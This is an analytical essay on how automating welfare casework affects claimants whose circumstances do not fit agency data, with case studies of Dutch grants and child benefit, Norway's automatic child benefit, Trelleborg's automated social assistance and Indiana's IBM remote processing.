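# How automating welfare casework affects claimants with complex cases

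## Discretion, burden and the promise of automating routine claims

Welfare agencies decide whether people qualify for payments such as child benefit, unemployment benefit, disability pensions and income support. Automating this casework means using software for some or all of the steps that officials once carried out: gathering data, checking the data against the rules, working out an amount and issuing the decision. Most of the software is rules-based, meaning that it applies rules written by people. A smaller number of systems use models that learn patterns from past cases. A decision is fully automated when an agency grants, refuses, suspends or classifies a claim without an official considering the individual case.

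The usual argument for automation is that most claims are simple, so if machines handle those, officials will have more time for complex ones. A complex case is a claim whose facts do not fit the agency's data or its standard rules, perhaps because the claimant's pay changes every week, a record is missing, two people disagree about who lives in a household, or an illness comes and goes. Research on discretion and on administrative burden bears on whether officials spend the extra time on such claims. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among outcomes when applying a rule to a particular person. Administrative burden is what a person has to go through to get a benefit.

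### One claim, from application to review

Suppose a hotel cleaner applies for income support after a back injury. The cleaner works shifts that change weekly and shares a flat with a cousin. An official at a counter who hears about the injury may also suggest a disability benefit, or may date the claim from an earlier phone call. On a web form, the cleaner must already know which benefit to choose.

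The agency then asks for three months of payslips, and one is missing because the hotel changed payroll firms. An official can take a bank statement instead, ring the hotel, or send the cleaner away to find the payslip. Deciding how to treat the cousin is harder. Many means tests count household income, and deciding whether two relatives who split the rent but cook separately form one household requires a judgement about how they live.

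The calculation is simple once someone has chosen the inputs, and nearly all the discretion lies in choosing them. For example, an official must decide which weeks represent the cleaner's normal earnings. Using the month before the injury, when the hotel was busy, may put the claim over the income limit, while using the previous quarter may put it under. Officials also have discretion after payments start. If the cleaner goes back to work and takes a double shift in August, an official may ignore the extra earnings as a one-off, adjust one month's payment, or record an overpayment and recover it at a rate the cleaner can afford.

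A year later the agency sends the renewal form to an old address. Someone may or may not ring before closing the case. If the payment stops at this point, the agency has made no finding that the cleaner earns too much. This is screening out, the loss of applicants or recipients because of the process rather than a decision on their eligibility. If the cleaner asks for a review, a second official can reconsider everything in the file. But if the web form had no space to record the separate cooking, the reviewer will have the same data the software used and will probably reach the same result.

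A salaried person who lives alone and whose employer reports pay to the tax office every month goes through the same stages, but hardly any of these choices arise. In this sense, a case is complex when the claimant's circumstances don't fit the database well, though the claimant may not find them complicated.

### Discretion at the front line

The standard account of these choices comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He grouped welfare workers with teachers, police officers and lower-court judges as "street-level bureaucrats", frontline workers who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or penalties. He argued that their decisions and routines add up to the policy that citizens experience, even when it differs from what the legislature wrote.

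Adding rules does not remove this discretion. Welfare regulations were so numerous, and changed so often, that workers could follow only the basic ones and had to choose among the rest. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format. Others require workers to respond to the individual, because society wants its agencies to be compassionate about special circumstances as well as impartial. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and clients' belief that workers can help them.

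Lipsky still did not admire how workers use their discretion. They have far more cases than they can handle properly, so they ration. The book's seventh chapter, *Rationing Services*, sorts the means of rationing into money, time, information and psychological strain. An agency that charges nothing for a benefit can still make people lose wages to attend an appointment, wait for hours, work out obscure procedures without help, or sit through degrading questions. New York City once tightened the application process at seven welfare centres, which cut their acceptance rate for new cases by 17%. Staff examined claims more closely, and the demand for more documents held numbers down by itself. Even an honest first-come, first-served queue favours the average client over people with extraordinary needs, because it provides no way to tell them apart at the outset.

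Talking to a person also does not guarantee that an unusual fact will come out. Lipsky drew on Carl Hosticka's study of lawyers who served poor clients and worked through standard intake forms. In an average 35-minute interview, the lawyer interrupted the client 10.4 times and the client interrupted the lawyer 3.8 times. Offices that expect standard cases ask standard questions, and the answers reinforce that expectation.

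He also doubted that relieving staff of routine tasks would do much for clients, because demand for a free service grows to meet the supply, as traffic on the Long Island Expressway grew to fill each new lane. When an agency hires another worker, the newcomer takes over files that colleagues had left inactive, so more people get served but each gets about as much time as before. Managers feel strong pressure to serve more people rather than serve them better, because they cannot easily measure the value of attention. One of his examples closely resembles the promise agencies now make. Schools brought in programmed learning materials to free teachers for intensive work with some pupils, but later criticized the materials for removing the teacher's feedback and encouraging regimentation.

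The argument about demand fits a legal aid office better than a child benefit office, because the number of children limits the number of child benefit claims, while the need for legal advice has no comparable limit. But the argument applies well enough to the time a complex claim can take, since an official can nearly always make one more call or look for one more document.

### The people who design the system

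In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that the frontline worker was disappearing from computerised agencies and that discretion had moved to the people who design the software. They limited this claim to large "decision factories", which apply a legal framework to thousands of similar cases, and excluded teaching, nursing and most policing.

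Bovens and Zouridis's main example is the Dutch system of student grants. Officials once treated a grant as a favour. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store data and print letters. Automating one step then forced the department to standardise the step before it. Letter templates required fixed categories of decision, which required a fixed method of assessment, which determined in advance which facts officials would collect. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal, an arrangement that Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy.

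A 1986 statute set out the assessment in great detail. Clerks typed in the forms, a computer program determined the outcome, and applicants could reach a person only by lodging a formal objection. After another reorganisation around 1996, the agency moved towards a "system-level bureaucracy". Students increasingly enter their own data, other agencies' databases supply more, and the remaining staff build systems, manage production, or handle questions and objections.

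Someone still has to decide what a vague word in the statute means, which database supplies "income", and which exceptions to include in the program. Designers and legal staff now make these choices once for everyone, and they can get the law wrong. For example, an administrative court rejected the way the rules on travel expenses had been translated into code in the student grant software.

Automation makes decisions rigid for people with unusual circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis also studied speeding fines, which the Netherlands moved from criminal to administrative law in 1990 as it automated them. Before then, a prosecutor might reduce the fine for a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing. Afterwards the law did not permit the reduction, and the collection agency had no means of considering it. They proposed remedies including hardship clauses, which let people raise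 circumstances that the algorithm does not cover, and a charter guaranteeing that a member of staff will assess a person's situation on request.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, returned to the argument with Dutch child benefit, another rules-based system. When a municipality registers a birth, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer made 77% of the decisions. Civil servants made the rest, either because a rule had flagged possible fraud or because the case crossed a border and the database lacked the facts. Some interpretations of the law were too complicated or too expensive to turn into code. Neither reason for sending a case to staff identifies the families who most need an official's time, and staff don't see the cases the system processes itself.

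Studies of other agencies show more varied effects. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina (2026) reviewed 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. They examined whether automation had curtailed officials' discretion, supported it with better information, or left it in place because officials worked around the system. Automation curtailed discretion most in employment services. Welfare agencies kept more human involvement, which Putri and Syahrina attribute to the complexity of the cases and the need for accountability and review. Police officers carried on much as before. Ten of the 21 studies came from Sweden and the Netherlands, so the pattern may partly reflect how those two states run their offices.

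Zouridis and colleagues report other Dutch research, which found that officials kept their discretion after computerisation and that the technology concealed it. An official who decides how to enter a hard-to-classify household on a screen still exercises discretion, even if the record contains only the entry. All this work measures how much discretion officials have and leaves open whether claimants with unusual circumstances end up better or worse off.

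### The case for less discretion

The record of the old Dutch grants office also supports automation. Its officials gave a girl less than a boy because they reasoned that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. A program with no data about the car could not base a decision on it.

Discretion may work against complex claims in particular. *Cream‐skimming at the frontline* (2022) examines officials' tendency to give priority to clients who are most likely to meet the agency's targets. The study argues that officials often cannot identify these clients directly, so they judge by administrative literacy, roughly a person's ability to deal with official information. If that is right, human officials already give low priority to confused claimants with complicated histories.

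Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system, a program that encodes specialist rules, supported the whole decision. Most of the errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. This was an early sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. On this evidence, a partly automated office may be worse than either a fully automated one or one without automation, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use software for routine work and leave judgement to officials.

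Automation can also remove forms. In a standard case, Dutch parents only have to check a pre-filled application for child benefit, and the payment rises without a new claim when a second child arrives. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, list uniform decisions, less corruption, faster decisions and lower costs among the effects that public bodies want from such technology. In *Digital discretion* (2018), Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles and concluded that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public service while weakening professional and relational ones. Zouridis and colleagues similarly conclude that automation in large agencies speeds up decisions, cuts paperwork and removes the prejudices of individual officials, but makes empathy with hard cases more difficult.

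These gains go mainly to people whose facts the registers already hold. For everyone else, consistency is limited by the data available. If the database has no field for a relevant difference between two people, a perfectly consistent system will treat them the same way.

### What claiming costs

In their 2018 book *Administrative Burden*, the American policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divided the burden of dealing with the state into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out which benefits exist, whether one might qualify, and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees, journeys and appointments needed to prove eligibility. Psychological costs are the stress, the stigma and the sense of losing control over one's affairs. The hotel cleaner faces all three in working out which benefit fits a back injury, hunting for the missing payslip,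 and explaining to a stranger how two cousins share a kitchen.

Herd and Moynihan stress that burdens result from political and administrative choices and fall hardest on people with the fewest resources to cope. Much of this overlaps with Lipsky's account of rationing, in which he explained why an overloaded agency has little reason to remove such obstacles. Herd and Moynihan measure the obstacles from the claimant's side.

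Automation can almost eliminate these burdens, as Dutch child benefit does for a family with a standard record. It can also shift work from officials to claimants. In the older kind of office, an official who rang the hotel about the payslip was doing part of the cleaner's compliance work. Without the official, the cleaner has to make the call or the claim fails. Errors in the data also create work for claimants. Zouridis and colleagues found that the automated agencies they studied expected citizens to notice and report mistakes, and that the procedure for changing a record did not always work well. Because agencies reuse each other's data, a wrong income figure at the tax office can spread to every means-tested scheme that relies on it. The claimant then has to find out which office produced the figure before anyone can correct it.

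### The promise in hours and in errors

Supporters and critics of automation mostly agree that software can decide simple claims, but they disagree about what agencies will do with the time it saves. Putri and Syahrina argue in general terms that such systems can select cases, prepare information and reduce officials' workload, especially where claims are numerous and similar. Supporters expect this to give officials time for the remaining claims. Critics predict that those claims will get less attention than before and that claimants will do the work officials no longer do.

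A hypothetical agency receives 1,000 claims. Of these, 800 are routine and take 20 minutes each (about 267 hours), and 200 are complex and take two hours each (400 hours). The caseload needs about 667 hours of staff time. The agency then fully automates the routine claims.

| What the agency does with its 667 staff hours | Hours left | Time for each complex case |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 667 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
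| Cuts them by 40%, in line with the work automated | 400 | 2 hours |
| Cuts them by 80%, in line with the number of claims automated | 133 | 40 minutes |

Automation has removed 80% of the claims but only 40% of the work. Complex cases benefit only if the agency cuts its staff hours by less than 40%, and any deeper cut leaves them worse off than before. An agency that budgets by the number of claims will cut too far, even if no one intends harm. Carney's Australian legal study, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), names efficiency and restraint on spending as a key driver of automated decisions in government, which is a reason to expect pressure for such cuts. The example also favours automation by assuming that none of the 800 claims comes back as a complaint. If 40 of them did, and each took as long as a complex case, the agency with 133 hours would have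 about 33 minutes for each of 240 cases.

A second invented example uses the same 1,000 claims to look at accuracy. Suppose officials got 5% of the routine claims and 10% of the complex ones wrong. That makes 40 and 20 errors, an overall rate of 6.0%. After automation, the error rate on routine claims falls to 1%, or 8 errors, but the rate on complex claims rises to 25%, or 50 errors, because staff have less time for them. The overall rate falls to 5.8%, or 58 errors.

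The agency can truthfully report that its decisions have become more accurate, even though complex claims, a fifth of the total, now account for 86% of all errors, up from a third. The error rate for complex claims could reach 26% before the overall rate stopped improving. By number of errors, the new system is marginally better. But a wrongful denial, the refusal of a benefit to someone who meets the legal conditions, can cost a disabled person their whole income, while many routine errors may amount to a few euros. Error figures also omit people who gave up on claiming, because their cases produce no wrong decision for an auditor to find. This is one reason to look at enrolment as well, which fell in Indiana after the state replaced local caseworkers with remote processing.

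### Routes back to a person

Much therefore depends on whether a complex case can get out of the automated process. An escalation path is any route by which a case leaves that process for a person, and there are four:

- Referral: the system itself passes the case to an official before anyone has decided it.
- Override: an official replaces the system's result with another.
- Internal review: the agency reconsiders its own decision, usually because the claimant has asked.
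- Appeal: the claimant takes the decision to a tribunal or court outside the agency.

Referral requires nothing of the claimant, but it works only if the software can detect that something is unusual. A missing record is easier to detect than a misleading payslip. Override depends on an official who has the authority, time and confidence to disagree with the software. The Dutch grant officials of the early 1980s were formally responsible for every decision, but in practice they accepted what the computer proposed. Internal review and appeal require the claimant to recognise a mistake and pursue it, which brings back the learning, compliance and psychological costs when the money may already have stopped.

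The people who decide cases through these routes also have different powers. Carney explains that Australia relies more on merits review, in which tribunals can remake every aspect of a decision, than on the courts. The United States emphasises open hearings before an agency adopts a new rule, which may prevent a bad system but do little for someone it has already refused. Carney judges that merits review, the courts and advance hearings have each failed as a check on automated welfare decisions in at least one country.

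Staff with the legal power to change a decision may not be able to change the data that records it. Zouridis and colleagues found Dutch systems in which staff could not delete the code for a decision the agency had withdrawn and could only add a note that the code was wrong. A claimant might therefore win and still have the old result on file.

Three questions therefore apply to every automated system: whom does the automated route leave out, who does the extra work, and who can change the result? Answering the first requires figures on people who dropped out as well as those the agency refused. The second requires evidence from claimants, which researchers do not always collect. For their Swedish study, Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers, but no applicants. The third depends on whether officials have the formal power to change a result, enough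 time to use it, and software that will accept the correction.

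## Norway and Sweden: automatic child benefit and automated social assistance

Dutch parents check a pre-filled application for child benefit, but Norway has paid most parents of newborn children without an application since 1998. Some Swedish municipalities have automated parts of social assistance, a much more complicated payment that goes to people with no other adequate means of support and depends on each household's income and expenses. Both countries use rules-based software. In Norway, families have to apply if their records raise a doubt, while in the Swedish town of Trelleborg everyone applies and the software identifies which applications need a caseworker.

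### From a birth to a payment

Child benefit suits automation because its rules are simple. According to *Can Computers Automate Welfare?* (Larsson and Haldar, 2021), the recipient must be a legal resident of Norway who cares for a child under 18, and normally only one parent can receive the money for each child. There is no income test, so nobody has to decide which weeks' wages count or who belongs to the household.

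Nav, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, runs Norway's automatic child benefit system. When a new child enters the national population register, the software uses the parents' details there to create a claim, normally in the mother's name, so she does not need to know about the benefit or apply for it. Nav then notifies her that payment is about to start, which gives her a chance to report a mistake, and caseworkers routinely check new claims for irregularities. If nobody objects, payment starts the month after the birth.

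### Families who must apply

The automatic route closes if the child is older than six months when the right to benefit begins. Nav's other exclusions fall into three groups:

- Residence: the mother is not on the register as a resident, the child was born abroad, or the claim comes under the rules of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or another social security agreement.
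- Family: a single parent may qualify for a higher rate, the parents want to split the benefit or pay it to the father, or the father receives or has received child benefit for other children.
- Care: a foster parent looks after the child, or the child has a guardian and must be the applicant.

According to Larsson and Haldar, in most of these situations the register holds the necessary data but leaves some uncertainty about entitlement. The designers dealt with that uncertainty by stopping the payment in every such case. The resulting rules are fairly blunt. The rule about fathers, for example, stops the payment to a couple whose new baby plainly qualifies, because the father once received the benefit for an older child.

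The documents an excluded parent must send depend on the reason for the exclusion. A foster parent sends proof of the placement. A foreign worker must send much more, as Nav's *Child benefit* (January 2025 version) shows. For example, a builder who works in Oslo while the children live with their other parent in Poland has to send a supplementary form, an employment contract, certificates proving parenthood, and identity numbers and home addresses for the whole family. A self-employed builder must also send invoices and accounts. Nav must then ask the Polish authorities whether Poland pays a similar benefit, because if the other parent works there, Norway may owe only the difference. Nav expects to take nine months to process such a claim and four months for other applications. A complaint about the result takes about ten weeks at the office that made the decision, and another twelve if the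 case goes on to Nav's appeals unit.

### How the two groups compare

Larsson (2020), in *Digitization or equality*, used process mining, which reconstructs the path of each case from the events an agency's computers log, to trace what happened to claims on each route. Larsson's criticism comes from someone who had worked at Nav for a decade, and Nav helped to finance the later paper with Haldar. Université Laval's summary of the study, *L’accès inégal aux services publics en ligne*, gives the main figures, which come from 109,724 claims in 2018. The table sets them beside the waiting times Nav published in 2025.

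| | Paid from the register | Must apply |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the claim | The child's entry in the register | The parent's application |
| Expected wait | Payment within two months of birth | Decision in four months, or nine under European rules |
| Case followed the standard process | 97.3% | 70.4% |
| Claim refused | 2.2% | 13.3% |

The gap in refusals is weaker evidence of harm than it appears. The software creates claims only for families who almost certainly qualify, so few of those claims should fail, while some people who apply by hand are ineligible. Larsson also could not distinguish applicants whom Nav refused from those who gave up partway. The 13.3% therefore includes correct refusals, wrongful denials and abandoned applications in unknown proportions.

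The figures on effort are easier to interpret. People who submitted their own applications were nine times as likely to have their case reviewed, and more than twice as likely to have to apply more than once. They also had to find out that the benefit existed and that, unlike most parents, they needed to ask for it. Finding this out may become harder as more parents receive the benefit automatically, because parents who never applied can't tell a new neighbour how to do it.

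Larsson and Haldar count 36,583 people who were paid child benefit automatically in 2019 and 16,840 who received it after applying, so 31.5% of recipients had applied. Neither figure includes parents whose applications failed, or those who were not paid automatically and never applied.

Larsson found that people on low incomes were disproportionately likely to have to apply. A larger proportion of households below 60% of median income was associated with a smaller proportion of automatic awards. This correlation does not establish the income of any particular applicant, but the rules make the finding plausible. Single parents can qualify for a higher rate, and parents who may be due that rate have to apply for it.

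The people Nav pays automatically are mostly long-term residents in conventional families. The number of foreign workers has grown since 1998, so the software now leaves out a larger proportion of eligible parents, although the law has stayed largely the same. A system that once covered nearly everyone in its target group can lose coverage in this way even if nobody changes it.

Automation has removed almost the whole burden of claiming for most parents, which is a real achievement. But an average across all parents would hide the difficulties of those who still have to apply. If a third of claims come from people who apply themselves, the refusal rate for the whole scheme is about 6%, which is not accurate for either group. Larsson's data cover a single year, so they cannot show whether applying is harder than it was before 1998. Families who still apply may be no worse off than under the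 old system, and the gap may exist only because claiming became easier for everyone else.

### Precision, inclusion and policy

Larsson and Haldar generalize from the Norwegian case to what they call the automation trilemma. An agency that wants to pay a benefit without applications aims to rarely pay the wrong person (precision), to automatically reach everyone who is entitled (inclusion), and to follow a welfare policy that legislators wrote for social reasons, without changing it to suit the software. They argue that an agency can achieve any two of these goals but must give up some of the third.

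Norway has kept precision and an independent policy but has given up inclusion. It could have achieved inclusion by paying everyone whom the register suggests might qualify, but it would then have made more mistaken payments. Alternatively, the legislature could have removed the groups that the software doesn't cover from the scheme. If foreign workers had no right to child benefit, the software would cover nearly everyone who did, but a great many families would lose money just to make automation easier.

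In 2016 Norway changed how it calculates sickness and family-related cash benefits, partly to reduce discretion and allow more digitalisation. The government said in its proposal that benefits would not fall. When Larsson and Haldar wrote, nobody had studied whether the change left some people worse off.

Automatic payment involves a trade-off between precision and inclusion, and Larsson's figures suggest that Norway may have given too much weight to precision. Of every 100 people who applied for the benefit themselves, about 87 received it. Paying all 100 from the start would have spared 87 people an application and left Nav with about 13 payments to recover. This estimate is crude, because some of the 13 may have qualified but never finished the form, and automatic payment would also have reached ineligible families who never applied. Larsson and Haldar add that mistaken payments burden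 recipients, who have to report them and pay the money back. Even so, requiring 87 eligible people to apply in order to prevent 13 doubtful payments needs some justification.

The trilemma tends to obscure a middle course between paying automatically and waiting for a full application. Sending a pre-filled claim, as the Dutch do, would suit many of Norway's excluded families. Nav could, for instance, ask a mother whether she lives alone with the child and take the rest from the register. This would do little for the builder with children in Poland, because the relevant records are held there.

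### Changes in Norway since the studies

Norway has since reduced back payments for parents who must apply for child benefit and do so late. They could previously receive up to three years of back payments. Under rules that took effect on 1 July 2024, with a transition until October, the limit is normally three months. Nav makes exceptions, for example when it gave the parent wrong information. At the current rate of 1,766 kroner a month, a parent who applies a year after becoming eligible now receives 5,298 kroner in back payments instead of 21,192. The limit does not affect parents who receive the benefit automatically.

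Automation has also spread beyond child benefit, which Larsson and Haldar described in 2021 as Nav's only fully automated programme. Nav (2024) also lists automated decisions in unemployment benefit, retirement pensions, parental benefit, child maintenance and care benefit. The software may now refuse all or part of an application without a caseworker looking at it, although it sends some of these cases to staff. Claimants have the right to ask for a caseworker's assessment, but this only helps those who know about it.

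### What the software decides in Trelleborg

Social assistance in Sweden combines a national standard amount for ordinary living costs with reasonable compensation for personal expenses, and someone has to judge what is reasonable. Municipalities run the scheme. In 2017 Trelleborg, an industrial town of about 45,000 people, became the first to let software make social assistance decisions. The town named the software Ernst and introduced it as a digital co-worker.

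Ernst uses robotic process automation, software that operates other programs as a clerk would. A manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that the town filmed a caseworker at work and programmed the software to repeat the steps. It logs into the case management system, copies in the details from the online form and prepares them for checking against other agencies' records.

Applicants first use an electronic identity and fill in a form about family, income and expenses. The instructions are in Swedish, English and Arabic, but applicants must answer in Swedish. At first the town asked for no proof and checked about one in ten applications. Since May 2019 it has required some documents from new applicants. Applicants then choose an appointment, often for the next day, with a caseworker who specialises in employment, and together they plan activities leading towards work.

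After that first meeting, recipients must reapply every month, and the software makes most of its decisions on these reapplications. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*, the software compares the recipient's income and expenses with the previous month's, draws on a database with information from seven agencies, and checks that the recipient has a current activity plan. If little has changed, it can issue a decision in under a minute, where staff might have taken two days. If the recipient's situation has changed significantly, it passes the application to a caseworker.

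According to municipal reports, software at least partly handles 85% of online applications and handles 30% alone. Refusals are harder to program than approvals because the town must justify them, and one manager admitted that the software might partly refuse an application that should have been approved. Caseworkers therefore deal with complicated refusals and appeals. They also take on people who cannot work, such as someone in treatment for drug addiction, who must supply a certificate instead of looking for a job.

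For complex cases, this design has an advantage over Norway's. When a recipient's circumstances change, the software refers the case to a caseworker, so the recipient does not have to recognise that something is unusual or know whom to ask. A recipient with irregular earnings would presumably get a caseworker's decision fairly often. The design is weaker when a change does not show on the form, such as when an illness has grown worse but income and rent have stayed the same.

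Claimants get limited help with appeals. Staff at the town's help desk print out the decision and explain how to challenge it, but they do not write the appeal because they do not want to be responsible if it fails. Finding grounds for an appeal can also be difficult. Simon Vinge, an economist at the social workers' union, spent over a year asking how the software reached its decisions and still did not know what led to a refusal. A journalist won access to the code in court, but its 136,000 lines in 127 files could not be fully understood without the data the software used.

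Norway's equivalent benefit is financial assistance, and Nav has put the application online. *Administrative burden in digital self-service* found that this created new burdens for vulnerable applicants, and that frontline workers gave them important help but sometimes added to their burdens.

### Where the saved time went

Civil servants in Trelleborg told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that automating routine decisions gave them more time for other work, such as analysing activity plans, expert opinions and appeals. The researchers class this work as "hard cases". The staff's account matches what automation is meant to achieve, but the evidence consists of eleven interviews with people who ran or worked in the system, together with the municipality's own reports. Nobody measured how long caseworkers spent on difficult applications before and after 2017.

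Much of the time also went to getting people into jobs. Trelleborg had moved social assistance from social services to its labour market agency and organised the work around that goal. *Handling welfare support with RPA* (Schlyter, 2018), a presentation from the municipality, contrasts an approach based on the right to support and "caretaking" with the town's preference for self-sufficiency, individual responsibility and "workplace first". This approach may serve an unemployed person with few other difficulties very well, but it is less obviously suited to someone whose claim is complicated by a disputed household or a fluctuating illness.

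When the town of Kungsbacka introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, though some later returned. They doubted that automated decisions were legal, and feared that a focus on employment would cause staff to miss other problems in a family, including problems with the children's welfare. Kungsbacka had not fully automated its decisions by early 2020, so the protest was at least as much about the reorganisation as the software.

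The staffing figures, if correct, are consistent with the objection. Eticas Foundation's *Trelleborg automated social benefits management* reports that the number of caseworkers fell from 11 to 3, a 73% cut, while software completes about 30% of online applications on its own. Caseworkers would therefore have less time for each remaining application, unless the software also saved them a great deal of work on those. However, the staffing figures are second-hand, from an earlier AlgorithmWatch report, and the drop may include some staff who moved to employment work.

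Trelleborg reported that more people had become self-supporting and that the cost of assistance had fallen. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen did not test these results. The number of recipients would also fall if people gave up applying.

The best evidence on outcomes comes from other municipalities. *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) compared 800 cases from four medium-sized municipalities, half from before the software was introduced and half from after. Decisions were far less generous in the later cases, especially for requests outside the national standard, where an official has to judge a household's particular needs.

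Stranz and colleagues found no significant relationship between the use of the software and the outcome of assessments, so the statistical analysis does not support the conclusion that the software made the offices less generous. Something else that changed over the same period, in policy or in the applications themselves, may explain the difference. The study does undermine the hope that officials with less paperwork will respond more generously to unusual needs, because people with such needs did worse even though officials had some relief from administration.

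Reports from staff are mixed. Svensson (2019) interviewed supervisors and caseworkers for *Automatisering* and found that automation could raise efficiency and free resources for other priorities, but with significant risks. A later presentation from Lund University (2023) lists quicker handling and more frequent meetings with clients among the effects, along with new administrative tasks and cases that the software cannot process.

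### The law in Sweden

The legality of Trelleborg's automated decisions was uncertain from the start. A 2018 legal change allowed state agencies to automate decisions, but municipalities were governed by a different act, which let their committees delegate decisions to an employee. Nearly everyone except Trelleborg and its lawyers thought this ruled out delegating decisions to software. In January 2020 the government ordered an inquiry.

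Sweden's new Social Services Act allows municipalities to provide some services without assessing each person's needs, but financial assistance always requires an individual assessment (Köpings kommun, *Så arbetar vi utifrån nya socialtjänstlagen*, 2025). Trelleborg has long maintained that it carries out individual assessments, because every recipient meets a caseworker when first applying and staff check any new circumstances. On that view, the software's monthly decisions only continue an assessment that a person has already made. This argument is reasonable for recipients whose circumstances have stayed the same, but weaker for those whose changes were not recorded on the form.

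Social assistance may become easier to automate. In its response to a government inquiry into incentives for recipients, Trelleborgs kommun (2025) supported tighter limits on assistance above the national standard and a cap for larger households. These proposals may be unrelated to automation, but they would reduce the part of social assistance that depends on an official's judgement, so more of it could be calculated by fixed rules.

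## Indiana: replacing local caseworkers with remote processing

In Indiana, irregular applications often ended in refusal, whereas Trelleborg's software passes an application to a caseworker when a recipient's circumstances change significantly. From October 2007 to December 2009, IBM processed Indiana's welfare claims through online forms, call centres and scanned documents, replacing face-to-face work by local caseworkers in 59 of the state's 92 counties. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) uses the unfinished rollout to measure who lost benefits.

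The system covered three programmes for people on low incomes. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), then known as food stamps, pays for groceries. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) gives cash to poor families with children, and Medicaid covers medical costs.

Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America. Officials also thought that caseworkers who knew their clients personally invited fraud, and one caseworker had colluded with members of a church congregation to take $62,000 in benefits. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, and about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The main aims were to reduce fraud and administrative costs, move more people into work and make applying more convenient, not to allow more time for difficult claims.

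The software was an early workflow system that took in applications, stored documents and distributed tasks to staff. Indiana automated the help that a caseworker used to give, but the state kept the final decision on eligibility, so those decisions were not fully automated.

### Claiming without a caseworker

Under the old system, a caseworker at the county office looked after a list of families and guided each one through the whole application. After the change, a computer put each step of a claim into a queue, and any available worker in the state could pick it up. A claimant who phoned twice spoke to two different people, neither of whom knew the case. Fred Gilbert, a retired caseworker who had spent 30 years with refugee families, called the result "piecework" when he described it to the writer Virginia Eubanks.

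In *Want to Cut Welfare?*, published in The Nation, Eubanks reported from Muncie, the largest city in the first group of counties. Applicants waited 20 or 30 minutes on hold, and some then missed the return call because they had run out of mobile phone minutes. People in wheelchairs could not always reach the phone before the caller hung up. A deaf woman, Dionna McGairk, could not make the operators understand the relay service she used for calls, and they told her to get help. Many applicants had no internet at home and went to the public library, where staff, and later volunteers, read out questions about their health and typed in the answers.

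Claimants also had to prove their eligibility again. IBM wanted every record in electronic form, so people had to resubmit documents that the county offices held only on paper. They faxed these to a processing centre in Marion, and so many disappeared that advocates called it a black hole. Wu and Meyer, citing Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), report that about 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007 and that nearly 283,000 had been lost by early 2009.

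According to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that later sued the state, the agency asked for as many as 20 to 30 documents and rejected the application if one was missing. Staff often assumed that claimants had caused mistakes and recorded them as failures to cooperate. Call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended a refusal just to make their processing times look better. A premature refusal counted as a case closed on time, which fits Lipsky's point that managers reward what they can measure.

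The hotel cleaner from the first section, who was missing one payslip, would have done badly under these rules. Indiana's forms allowed claimants to send substitute documents, but eligibility workers were no longer authorized to act on their own to help a claimant obtain proof.

Eubanks also recognises that, until the 1960s, white caseworkers in the United States used subjective rules about "suitable" homes to exclude African-American families. But her reporting from Muncie describes people who lost benefits they appeared to qualify for, such as Christina King, a working mother of three with diabetes who went seven months without insulin after her Medicaid stopped.

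Eubanks counts more than a million refusals and terminations by 2009, 54% more than in the previous three years. This figure does not isolate the effect of automation, because unemployment in Indiana more than doubled during the recession. When more people apply, an agency refuses more of them even if it treats each claim the same way as before.

### Comparing the counties

Wu and Meyer compared counties that had the new system with counties that did not. IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, another 27 in March 2008 and 20 more in May 2008. The state had planned to cover all 92 counties but stopped the rollout in January 2009 because the system was performing badly. The 59 automated counties contained 48% of the state's caseload.

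The researchers linked the state's monthly benefit records for nearly 3 million recipients to federal tax records, which gave each person's income before the change. They left out the two most populous counties, Marion (which contains Indianapolis) and Lake (near Chicago), because neither resembled any automated county. That left 31 counties for comparison.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates an equation of this form:

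log(recipients) = county effect + month effect + δ × automated + population controls

The county effect controls for permanent differences between counties, and the month effect controls for statewide changes, such as a recession. The variable "automated" equals one for a county from the month it received the system, and δ is approximately the proportional change that followed. If enrolment rose from 100 to 120 in the comparison counties and from 100 to 102 in the automated ones, the method would estimate a 15% fall, even though enrolment in the automated counties had risen.

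The estimate is valid only if enrolment in both groups of counties would have followed similar trends without IBM's system, which nobody can observe directly. The state did not choose the automated counties at random, and they were smaller, poorer and more rural than the others. But SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for 18 years, through booms and recessions, and unemployment followed similar paths after the rollout. Adding counties across the state border to the comparison group gave very similar results for SNAP.

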